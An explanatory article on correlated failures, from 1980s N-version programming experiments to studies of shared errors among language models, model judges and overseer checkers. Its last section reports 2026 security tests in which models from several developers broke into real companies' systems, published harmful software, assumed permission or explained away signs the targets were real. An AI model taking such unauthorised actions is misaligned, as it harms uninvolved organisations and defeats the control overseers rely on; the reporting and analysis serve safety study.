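A developer that trains a model from scratch does not inherit the flaws in another company's weights, so a customer might hope that models from rival developers will at least make different mistakes. Engineers once had the same hope about human programmers. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions on every input and takes the majority answer.

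By the mid-1980s some safety systems used a simpler arrangement with two versions. Two different programs controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs gave different outputs. Neither system could detect a mistake that both of its programs made in the same way.

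### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for an imaginary missile defence system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

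Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. They compared the 241 results each program produced per input with those of a trusted reference program, and counted a failure if even one was wrong. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those eight programs failed at once.

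A shared teacher can't explain this, because the common faults appeared at both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

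Avizienis and several of his former students blamed Knight and Leveson's result on casual programming methods. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. A NASA team using 20 programs from four universities had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

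In Knight and Leveson's experiment, individual programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while groups of three that voted failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. Judging by each program's failure count, voting would have cut failures more than 600-fold if the programs had failed independently.

### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why this could happen. Their explanation starts with how hard each input is. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version fails on input x, if someone picks the version at random from all those that programmers might write. When two programmers work separately, the chance that both versions fail on x is θ(x) times θ(x), or θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use, gives:

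P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between inputs. If two versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability (E[θ])². Since a variance is never negative, they fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard.

Suppose θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.5 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.005² = 0.000025 of inputs. In fact, both fail on a quarter of the hard 1%, which is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 of all inputs, a hundred times as many. This happens even though neither programmer has influenced the other, because one version fails only on hard inputs, where the other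 has an even chance of failing too.

A vote among three versions fails when at least two of them do, which happens with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. At θ = 0.5 this is also 0.5, so the vote fails as often as a single version. If θ is higher than 0.5, voting is worse than using a single version, because the majority is usually wrong. In the table, a single version always fails on 0.5% of inputs, and only the spread of the failures changes.

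| Where versions fail | Two versions both fail | A vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.005 on every input | 0.0025% | 0.0075% |
| θ = 0.1 on 5% of inputs | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| θ = 0.5 on 1% of inputs | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| θ = 0.8 on 0.625% of inputs | 0.4% | 0.56% |

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own θ, and the chance that both versions fail becomes E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂). The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other.

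Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If one method fails half the time on 1% of inputs and the other fails half the time on a different 1%, the two versions never fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that a system with different methods therefore need not do worse than independence predicts.

Which model fits AI developers depends on how different their methods are. Google and Anthropic have separate managers, but they train similar kinds of network on much of the same public text. If the same inputs are hard for both companies' models, the models can fail together despite separate management.

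### The experiment repeated with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used five agent systems: Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and the open-source OpenCode. Together they ran 23 models, and each model had to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received the original specification word for word, with 15 worked examples.

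Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. Twelve of the others didn't produce the required program, five produced one that crashed and four one that gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, including all 11 from Codex.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. The ratio was about ten for the students in 1986, but the smaller ratio does not mean that the agents were more independent. One program failed 10,469 times, so often that chance overlap with its failures accounts for roughly 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Among programs in the same language, the number of joint failures ranged from 17 times the expected number for Python to 155 times for Pascal.

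Ron and colleagues also checked whether pairs of programs from different agent systems did better than pairs from the same one. They could compare failures only in pairs where both programs had failed at least once.

| | Different agent systems | Same agent system |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 907 | 221 |
| Pairs in which both programs failed at least once | 158 | 52 |
| Of these, failed on exactly the same inputs | 87 (55%) | 34 (65%) |
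| Of these, no positive correlation | 50 (32%) | 6 (12%) |

Changing the agent system therefore helped a little, but more than half of the comparable pairs still failed on identical inputs. Using different agent systems also does not always mean using different developers' models. OpenCode ran Google's Gemma models as well as Alibaba's Qwen, and Cursor's Composer 2 descends from a Moonshot model. A comparison strictly between developers might show slightly less overlap in failures.

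### One mistake in eighteen programs

Most of the failures came from a single mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether certain sets of three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all of them has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

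According to the published counts, 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and 16 of those 18 programs failed on no other inputs. θ was therefore about 18/48, or 0.375, on these inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's formula then gives a failure rate of about 32% for a vote of three programs. The actual rate across all possible groups of three was 31%, hardly better than the 37.5% for a single program.

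Ron and colleagues nevertheless found a large benefit from voting. The 17,296 possible groups of three programs failed 130.99 times on average, compared with 387.44 for single programs. No group failed more than 419 times, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

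Much of that benefit comes from outvoting the one very bad program, which contributes 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program average. Without that program, using groups of three instead of single programs would reduce the mean only from about 173 failures to about 123. A longer entry test would also have solved the problem with fewer resources. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, but almost no chance of passing 1,000.

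The circle mistake is much harder to catch with random tests. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million passes 200 tests 92% of the time, and 1,000 tests about two-thirds of the time. A larger vote, among all 48 programs, would have given the right answer on the 419 inputs, because 30 of the programs did.

### Ambiguous wording and an old specification

A shared failure could also come from the specification. Ron and colleagues trace many of the common failures to places where the specification is hard or ambiguous. The circle conditions can fairly be called hard, but they are not ambiguous, because the specification plainly states the test, which is whether a circle of the given radius can contain the points.

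Ambiguity in the specification better explains the failures in two conditions about angles. The specification allows a programmer to measure an angle in either direction, and programs from one Gemini model measured it in the opposite direction from the reference program. Both methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the specification calls for comparing numbers to only six significant digits, so the methods can disagree when an angle is very close to the limit. The Gemini programs arguably followed the specification and failed only because the reference program measured angles in the other direction.

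In 1986 Knight and Leveson denied that an ambiguous specification had caused any of the faults their programs shared. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed unclear passages, and they considered the remaining mistakes too subtle to blame on its wording. The circle mistake supports their view that some parts of a problem are harder than others, for models as well as people.

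The age of the specification is a more serious limitation. Knight and Leveson printed it in full with their paper, so the models may have seen it in training, perhaps with programs that other people wrote for it. Correct programs would have made the agents look more reliable than they would be on a new task. Several models could also have learned the same error from a popular program with the circle mistake. The experiment can't separate these effects. It also included only one attempt with each combination of agent, model and language, so another run would probably give different counts.

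Even if the shared failures came from exposure to published solutions in training, they would still matter, because a company that used one model to check another would miss them. But the effect could be much larger or smaller for a task with no published solutions.

### When human and AI programs fail on different inputs

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared AI-written programs with thousands that people had written before language models were common. They used 14 models and three old problems from a programming contest site. They counted a pair of programs as failing only when both programs failed. This is generous, because a user who gets two different answers still has to know which one is right.

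The table shows how many times lower the failure rate was for a pair of programs than for a single program. Almeida and colleagues removed the worst programs until the average failure rate of the rest fell to the value in the first column.

| Problem and average failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
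| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

At such low failure rates, most of the remaining programs are perfect, and a few faults can change the result greatly. Even so, a human program and an AI program usually made the best pair. In some groups of programs for the 3n+1 problem, human and AI programs failed together less often than they would if their failures were independent, the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for.

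The 3n+1 results show how programs can fail together. Each program receives two numbers and must find the longest sequence that a certain rule produces from any starting number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, about 43% of human programs failed, compared with only about 2.5% of programs from commercial models. The tests appear to pair every number from 1 to 100 with every number from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 of those pairs. Many people had probably assumed that the smaller number always comes first.

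The commercial models may have avoided this trap because people have discussed the problem online for years. If so, they might not avoid a similar trap in a new problem. The advantage of mixed pairs may also shrink as more programmers write code with AI, since the human-written programs will then contain some of the same mistakes.

### What a vote among models gains

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on 224 contest problems in five languages. It excluded programs that failed three basic tests. A single remaining program passed every test for its problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote of three programs and 91% for a vote of five.

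Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much voting would have helped if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three programs from one model achieved 27% of that possible gain, while voting among three from a mix of models achieved 44%. With five programs, the figures were 24% and 44%. Mixing models therefore works better than repeated attempts by one model, but it still achieves less than half of the possible gain.

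The choice of models matters a good deal. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least correlated failures of any pair, and three-way votes combining them achieved 59% of the possible gain. Weaker models tended to fail the same tests. Most of the 12 models were small or no longer new when the study appeared, so pairs of today's leading models might do better. However, stronger models also repeated their own mistakes across attempts.

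Some of this overlap arises because certain tests are hard for every model, which also complicates comparisons of multiple-choice answers. The cause matters little to a user, because a vote among the programs fails whether they share a flaw or the input is difficult.

Programs can also fail on different inputs for the same reason. For one problem, about how values connect on a grid, Nogueira and colleagues examined 34 flawed programs and found 16 different patterns of failure. Most of these patterns arose because the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's size, and ignored how the values were arranged. An inspector who looked only at the test results would overestimate how different the programs were.

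The three studies disagree about whether writing programs in different languages helps. Almeida and colleagues found large gains from some combinations, such as C++ with Java. In Nogueira's study, mixing languages raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 37% to 44%. In Ron's experiment, 81 of the 146 comparable pairs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. The type of mistake may explain the difference. Using the wrong circle is an error in any language, but a number too large for the format a C program stores it in may cause no trouble in Python.

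Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, concluded from earlier research that using different versions of a program clearly brings some improvement, but that experts did not agree on how much. A hospital that uses two rival models to check prescriptions can't work out the risk of both failing by multiplying their error rates. It would have to test both on the same prescriptions and count how often they fail together.

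A customer should also test each model alone. The most reliable mixed pair in Nogueira's study, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97% of problems by voting, while GPT-OSS alone solved 98%. Voting is therefore most useful to a customer who can't tell which model is best, or who needs protection in case one is unexpectedly bad.

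## Wrong answers that different developers' models share

When two programs fail on the same input, they may produce different wrong results, and the user can tell from the mismatch that something has gone wrong. The user has no such sign when two models give the same wrong answer, which also happens with models from rival developers.

### How often two wrong models agree

Multiple-choice tests make it easy to count shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues looked only at the questions that both got wrong.

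When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 60% of the time on HELM and 42% of the time on Hugging Face. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time, respectively.

Choosing models from different companies did little to prevent matching wrong answers. After allowing for accuracy and some other features, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, pairs from the same company gave the same answer more often than other pairs by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both missed. The regression implies about 74% for two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average. More accurate models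 are both wrong less often, but when they are, comparing their answers is less likely to reveal the error.

Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions. They chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of those, so a customer who bought both would have got very little variety. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

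### Newer models and other tasks

The HELM models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. More recent models also share mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than a single model.

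On 300 other cases, the three models averaged 71%, and their vote scored 68%. Some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable disagreements with the people who labelled the data.

Testing models in pairs can understate the risk that every available model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, on competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, whereas the estimate based on pairs was little more than 2%. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, however, and an error in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail.

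*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

Forecasts show a similar but more complicated pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

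Some of the events happened as early as 2019, so the models may have read about the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were confident and right. Without those questions, the average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. This filter would miss an outcome that only one or two of the models had seen.

A bigger problem is that this measure can be high even if the models share no particular belief. Two forecasters who give every event a 40% chance have perfectly correlated errors, because the same outcomes surprise both. So part of the 0.77 probably reflects how unpredictable the events were.

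### When one model marks another's work

Companies often use one model to judge another's answers, because models are cheaper and faster than people. If the judge would have made the same mistake, it marks the mistake as correct.

A hypothetical example shows how shared wrong answers can inflate a score. A judge model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and the company uses its answers as the answer key. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, including 5 that the judge got wrong, and both are wrong on another 15. If the two models give the same wrong answer to a third of those 15, as random guessers would on average, the weaker model gains 5 marks it doesn't deserve and loses 5 that it does, so its score is still 60. If they agree on 60% of the 15, or 9 questions, its score is 64, and if they are close relatives and agree on 14, its score is 69.

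A model that is better than the judge is underrated instead, because it gets no credit for right answers to questions that the judge got wrong. When Kim and colleagues used leading models as judges on the two leaderboards, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or model family, and underrated more accurate ones. A company that relies on such scores could choose a weaker model related to the judge over a better one from another developer.

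These judges compared only final answers. Hossain and colleagues tested judges that read complete responses, and those judges still shared many errors, although reading a model's reasoning might help a judge notice more.

Shared errors can also make small differences between models look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues had ten judges, built from five small open-weight models, compare good responses with worse ones. In up to 28% of these comparisons, the difference was statistically significant when every vote counted as separate evidence, but not when each question counted only once.

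### Applicants whom every firm rejects

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market. They had 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI score how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. Every simulated firm advertised the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest.

When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants to interview, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked its quarter at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

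The gap overstates the harm, because some applicants were probably a poor match for the job and 20 good recruiters would have rejected them too. If all 20 firms had used one model, the same 25% of applicants would have got every interview and the other 75% would have got none. Using different models therefore gave many people a chance they would not have had with a single shared model. The results differed fairly little between firms choosing their models at random, all buying from one company, or using each company's latest model.

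The results changed when each firm could hire only one person and each person could take only one job. If every firm used the same model, the people it favoured had many offers and more often got a job they wanted. Firms did worst under this arrangement, hiring fewer of the best-matched applicants. They did best with the latest models, even though those agreed with each other more than randomly chosen models did, so accuracy helped firms more than variety did.

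### Shared training data as a cause

The most obvious explanation for shared mistakes is that developers train their models on much of the same public text. If a misconception appears on thousands of web pages, several developers' models can learn it separately.

Spiro offers some indirect evidence that the models learned their biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT was available, human forecasters on Metaculus were too confident about much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. But the comparison used only five topics, and the resemblance disappeared for questions settled after ChatGPT's launch.

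Models can also share a mistake because the same examples are missing from their training data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analyse this mathematically for simple programs that learn to answer yes or no. Suppose firms train hiring programs on records of past applicants, and one applicant in 100 is well qualified but has an unusual background. The probability that a sample of 100 records includes no such applicant is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Every program trained on that sample may then reject such people, and training more programs on the same records won't help. With a sample of 500 records, the probability falls below 1%. If two firms collected separate samples of 100, the probability that both would miss the group is 13%.

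Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that 38 models from 20 providers gave answers with similar meanings to open-ended questions. They suspect this is because developers' data, architectures and training methods have converged, and that distillation may have contributed. Subliminal learning is probably a minor cause of similarity between rival developers' models, since it is usually weak between models with different starting weights.

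Shared public text probably isn't the whole explanation. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which also learn from public text. The small models made many more mistakes, though, and most of those may have come from a lack of ability. Training on human preferences may be another cause, but when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a little of this training, the correlation between their errors fell slightly.

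### Does difficulty explain the agreement?

Models might also fail together simply because some questions are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using data from the same two leaderboards. Kim and colleagues, whose paper Garg also co-wrote, had already acknowledged that their measure ignored differences in difficulty.

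Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and uses them to predict how likely the model is to answer correctly. Only agreement beyond what these predictions imply counts as excessive. When they assumed that all questions were equally hard, the models looked strongly correlated, as in earlier research. When they let difficulty vary, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted.

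This is weaker as a refutation than it sounds, because the method estimates difficulty from the same models it is testing. If every model misses a question, the question counts as hard, even if the models have all learned the same false fact. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training data. Some of the correlation among OpenAI's models returned as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models, because the added models disagreed with OpenAI's on some questions and the method could no longer attribute all the agreement to difficulty.

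The same thing happened with 40 programs of one simple type that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Their errors looked unrelated until Jo and colleagues added programs of other types. Similarities among programs can therefore go unnoticed when the programs are compared only with others of the same type.

Jo and colleagues also made this more likely by treating each answer option as a separate item. A wrong option that most models choose then counts as difficult to reject, so the baseline predicts that models will choose it. This could explain away errors like the ones on Colombian law, which a lawyer might reasonably call shared misconceptions.

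Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide in advance which factors are legitimate. They leave open whether the agreement on HELM is real monoculture. On Hugging Face, models clustered by developer and family, and strengths in particular subjects did not explain the clusters. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the agreement there is real monoculture.

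One way to avoid the circularity is to measure difficulty using answers from people or models other than those being tested. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, and treated a pair as harder if the people disagreed more. Nine models from seven families voted on how the sentences were related and were right 72% of the time. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, and that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty with small open-weight models, and the correlation between leading models stayed at about 0.47 on their main test.

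Neither result is decisive. The sentences that people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for models. The small models were also a poor guide to what is hard for leading models, since the two groups shared few errors.

Some evidence also supports the sceptics. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found little pattern in the errors of 24 models beyond their overall skill. The largest part of the remaining pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model. Two models that both tend to guess C would share wrong answers without sharing any false belief.

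### The number an overseer needs

The dispute is about whether models agree more than they should, and the answer depends on the baseline. An overseer who uses one model to check another mainly needs to know how often both will accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate this as:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

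Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. The table applies the formula to a model that accepts 10% of false claims and a checker that accepts 5%.

| Correlation between errors | False claims both accept | First model's mistakes that the checker misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 18% |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 31% |
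| 0.6 | 4.4% | 44% |

The checker can't miss more than half of the first model's mistakes in this example, because it accepts only half as many false claims.

This correlation is not adjusted for difficulty. An overseer who adjusted for it would underestimate how many mistakes get through.

The overseer's best remedy for shared mistakes depends on their cause. If the models fail because the question is hard, another developer's model of similar ability will probably fail too, and a more capable model or a human expert would be more useful. If the models learned the same mistake from the same text, a model with different training data might catch it.

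Choosing a checker from another model family does not reliably prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one classifier, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With the other classifier, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an overseer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made each model.

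Selecting models more carefully reduces shared wrong answers slightly. Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models whose answers to open-ended questions differed most in structure. On ten other tests, a majority of the group gave the same wrong answer to 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for groups of similar ability.

Measuring joint error normally requires questions with known answers, which an overseer often doesn't have. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking both models about two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they have accepted the same false one, and nobody has to know which it is. On three sets of questions, 8% to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false, and this check gave lower bounds of 2% to 11%. It can't detect the rest, because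 two models that accept the false statement and reject the true one are as consistent as two models that are right.

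## Intrusions by several developers' models during tests in 2026

Models from rival developers can also make the same error about their environment. In security tests in 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' systems, which they had mistaken for part of an exercise. The same contractor, the Israeli start-up Irregular, had built the tests for all four companies.

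In these tests, known as capture-the-flag exercises, the tester hides secret information (the "flag") in an imitation network, and the model has to break in and find it. Developers want to know what a model could do for a criminal, so they usually switch off the filters that would block hacking requests in the public product. Irregular's imitation network had a route to the real internet, and these tests are safe only without one.

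### What happened at each developer

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its internal tests and entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and found three intrusions the next day.

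In each case, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, took login details and reached several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and used what it gained to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model entered an unrelated company's system and stopped after identifying the company as real. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed any of this, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach.

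Anthropic's search had missed a fourth case, which its staff found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was to investigate the incidents. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. After this discovery, Anthropic extended its search far beyond its cybersecurity tests, to 481 million records, and found nothing else as serious.

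According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), the other developers learned of their cases from Irregular in late July.

| Developer | What its models entered | Public since | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several organisations' systems, in four incidents | 30 July (three) and September (one) | At first an operational failure, later also a fault in the models |
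| OpenAI | One real website | 4 August | A misconfigured test |
| Meta | One company's system | 5 August | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | Three companies' systems | 18 September | The model acted appropriately |

OpenAI (2026) reported that its model, too, had been told it had no internet access and had mistaken a real website for a fictional target with the same name. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

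Willison (2026) notes that Google knew about its case for weeks and disclosed it only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, defended the silence on the grounds that Gemini had "acted appropriately". Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model took no information and ended each intrusion once it had worked out that it was in the wrong system. By then, Gemini had already gained access to three companies that had not agreed to a test.

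### One contractor's open connection

The simplest explanation for the intrusions is a single mistake by one supplier, Irregular. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to one scenario, in which a model helps a dishonest employee reach a company's private data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company and didn't notice that a little-known real website already used it. Irregular concludes that the cases are "not materially separate incidents".

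The evidence for a common cause is strong. Models from several developers are very unlikely to have chosen the same obscure website by chance. All four of Anthropic's incidents also happened in Irregular's tests, even though Anthropic also searched many other kinds of records. Anthropic believes none of the four would have happened if the tests had been sealed as intended.

But a single scenario can't account for all the incidents. Anthropic's first three came from three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. Google's model entered three companies' systems, but Irregular describes only one site with the same name and another with a similar one. The open internet connection is a better candidate for the common cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a related objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in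 AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Renaming the fictional company would fix one scenario but leave the internet connection open in the others.

Irregular and Anthropic also describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions included the internal addresses where the model should find its target, while Anthropic says they set no limits on where Claude could look. Both accounts may be correct, since instructions can include a target's address without forbidding the model to go anywhere else.

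### Did the models discount signs that the targets were real?

An open connection explains how the models could reach real companies but not why they attacked them. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. A second explanation is that developers train their models in similar ways that make them too ready to treat their surroundings as an exercise.

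Anthropic moved towards part of this explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, largely because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. By September it regretted relying on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed recklessness in pursuing the task and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

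The change followed experiments in which researchers restarted a model from a point in the original record and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier part of the run. Those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real, so the model was able to interpret the evidence correctly.

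Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it had permission to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

These experiments are good evidence about Claude, but the explanation also depends on evidence about other developers' models, and there is little of it. Google's account suggests that Gemini recognised sooner that a company was real, though one good outcome is weak evidence. Anthropic's research model also stopped by itself, but it usually continued the attack when researchers restarted it from earlier points.

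Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their models were told, falsely, that they had no internet access. Security tests often include realistic details on purpose, so a model that trusted its instructions had some reason to mistake a real website for an imitation. Several models could therefore have made the same mistake because they were given the same wrong information, regardless of how they were trained.

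Irregular's open connection can't explain the unsanctioned actions found in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). From 25 to 28 July, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would, and told them which networks they were allowed to attack. In 122 attempts, AISI still found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest involved Mythos 5.

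This is weak support for the idea that models from more than one developer will go beyond their instructions to finish a task. AISI had not explained how the agents could and could not use the internet, and it was unsure how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people. Mythos 5 may also be a poor guide to other models. In Anthropic's imitation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If one developer's models differ that much, similar training across the industry can't fully explain the behavior.

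Anthropic looked for a cause in its own training but found no definite one. It did find examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they did not become more common as training continued. A fairer test of the explanation would run every developer's latest models through the same sealed scenario, with the same instructions and the same signs that the target is real.

### What coincidence can and can't explain

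Coincidence is a poor explanation for four developers' models going wrong in the same contractor's tests, though it does explain some details. Irregular happened to choose a name that a real company used, and the website happened to have weak security. Irregular argues that most leading models could easily have entered the site, so it thinks the incident reveals little about any particular model.

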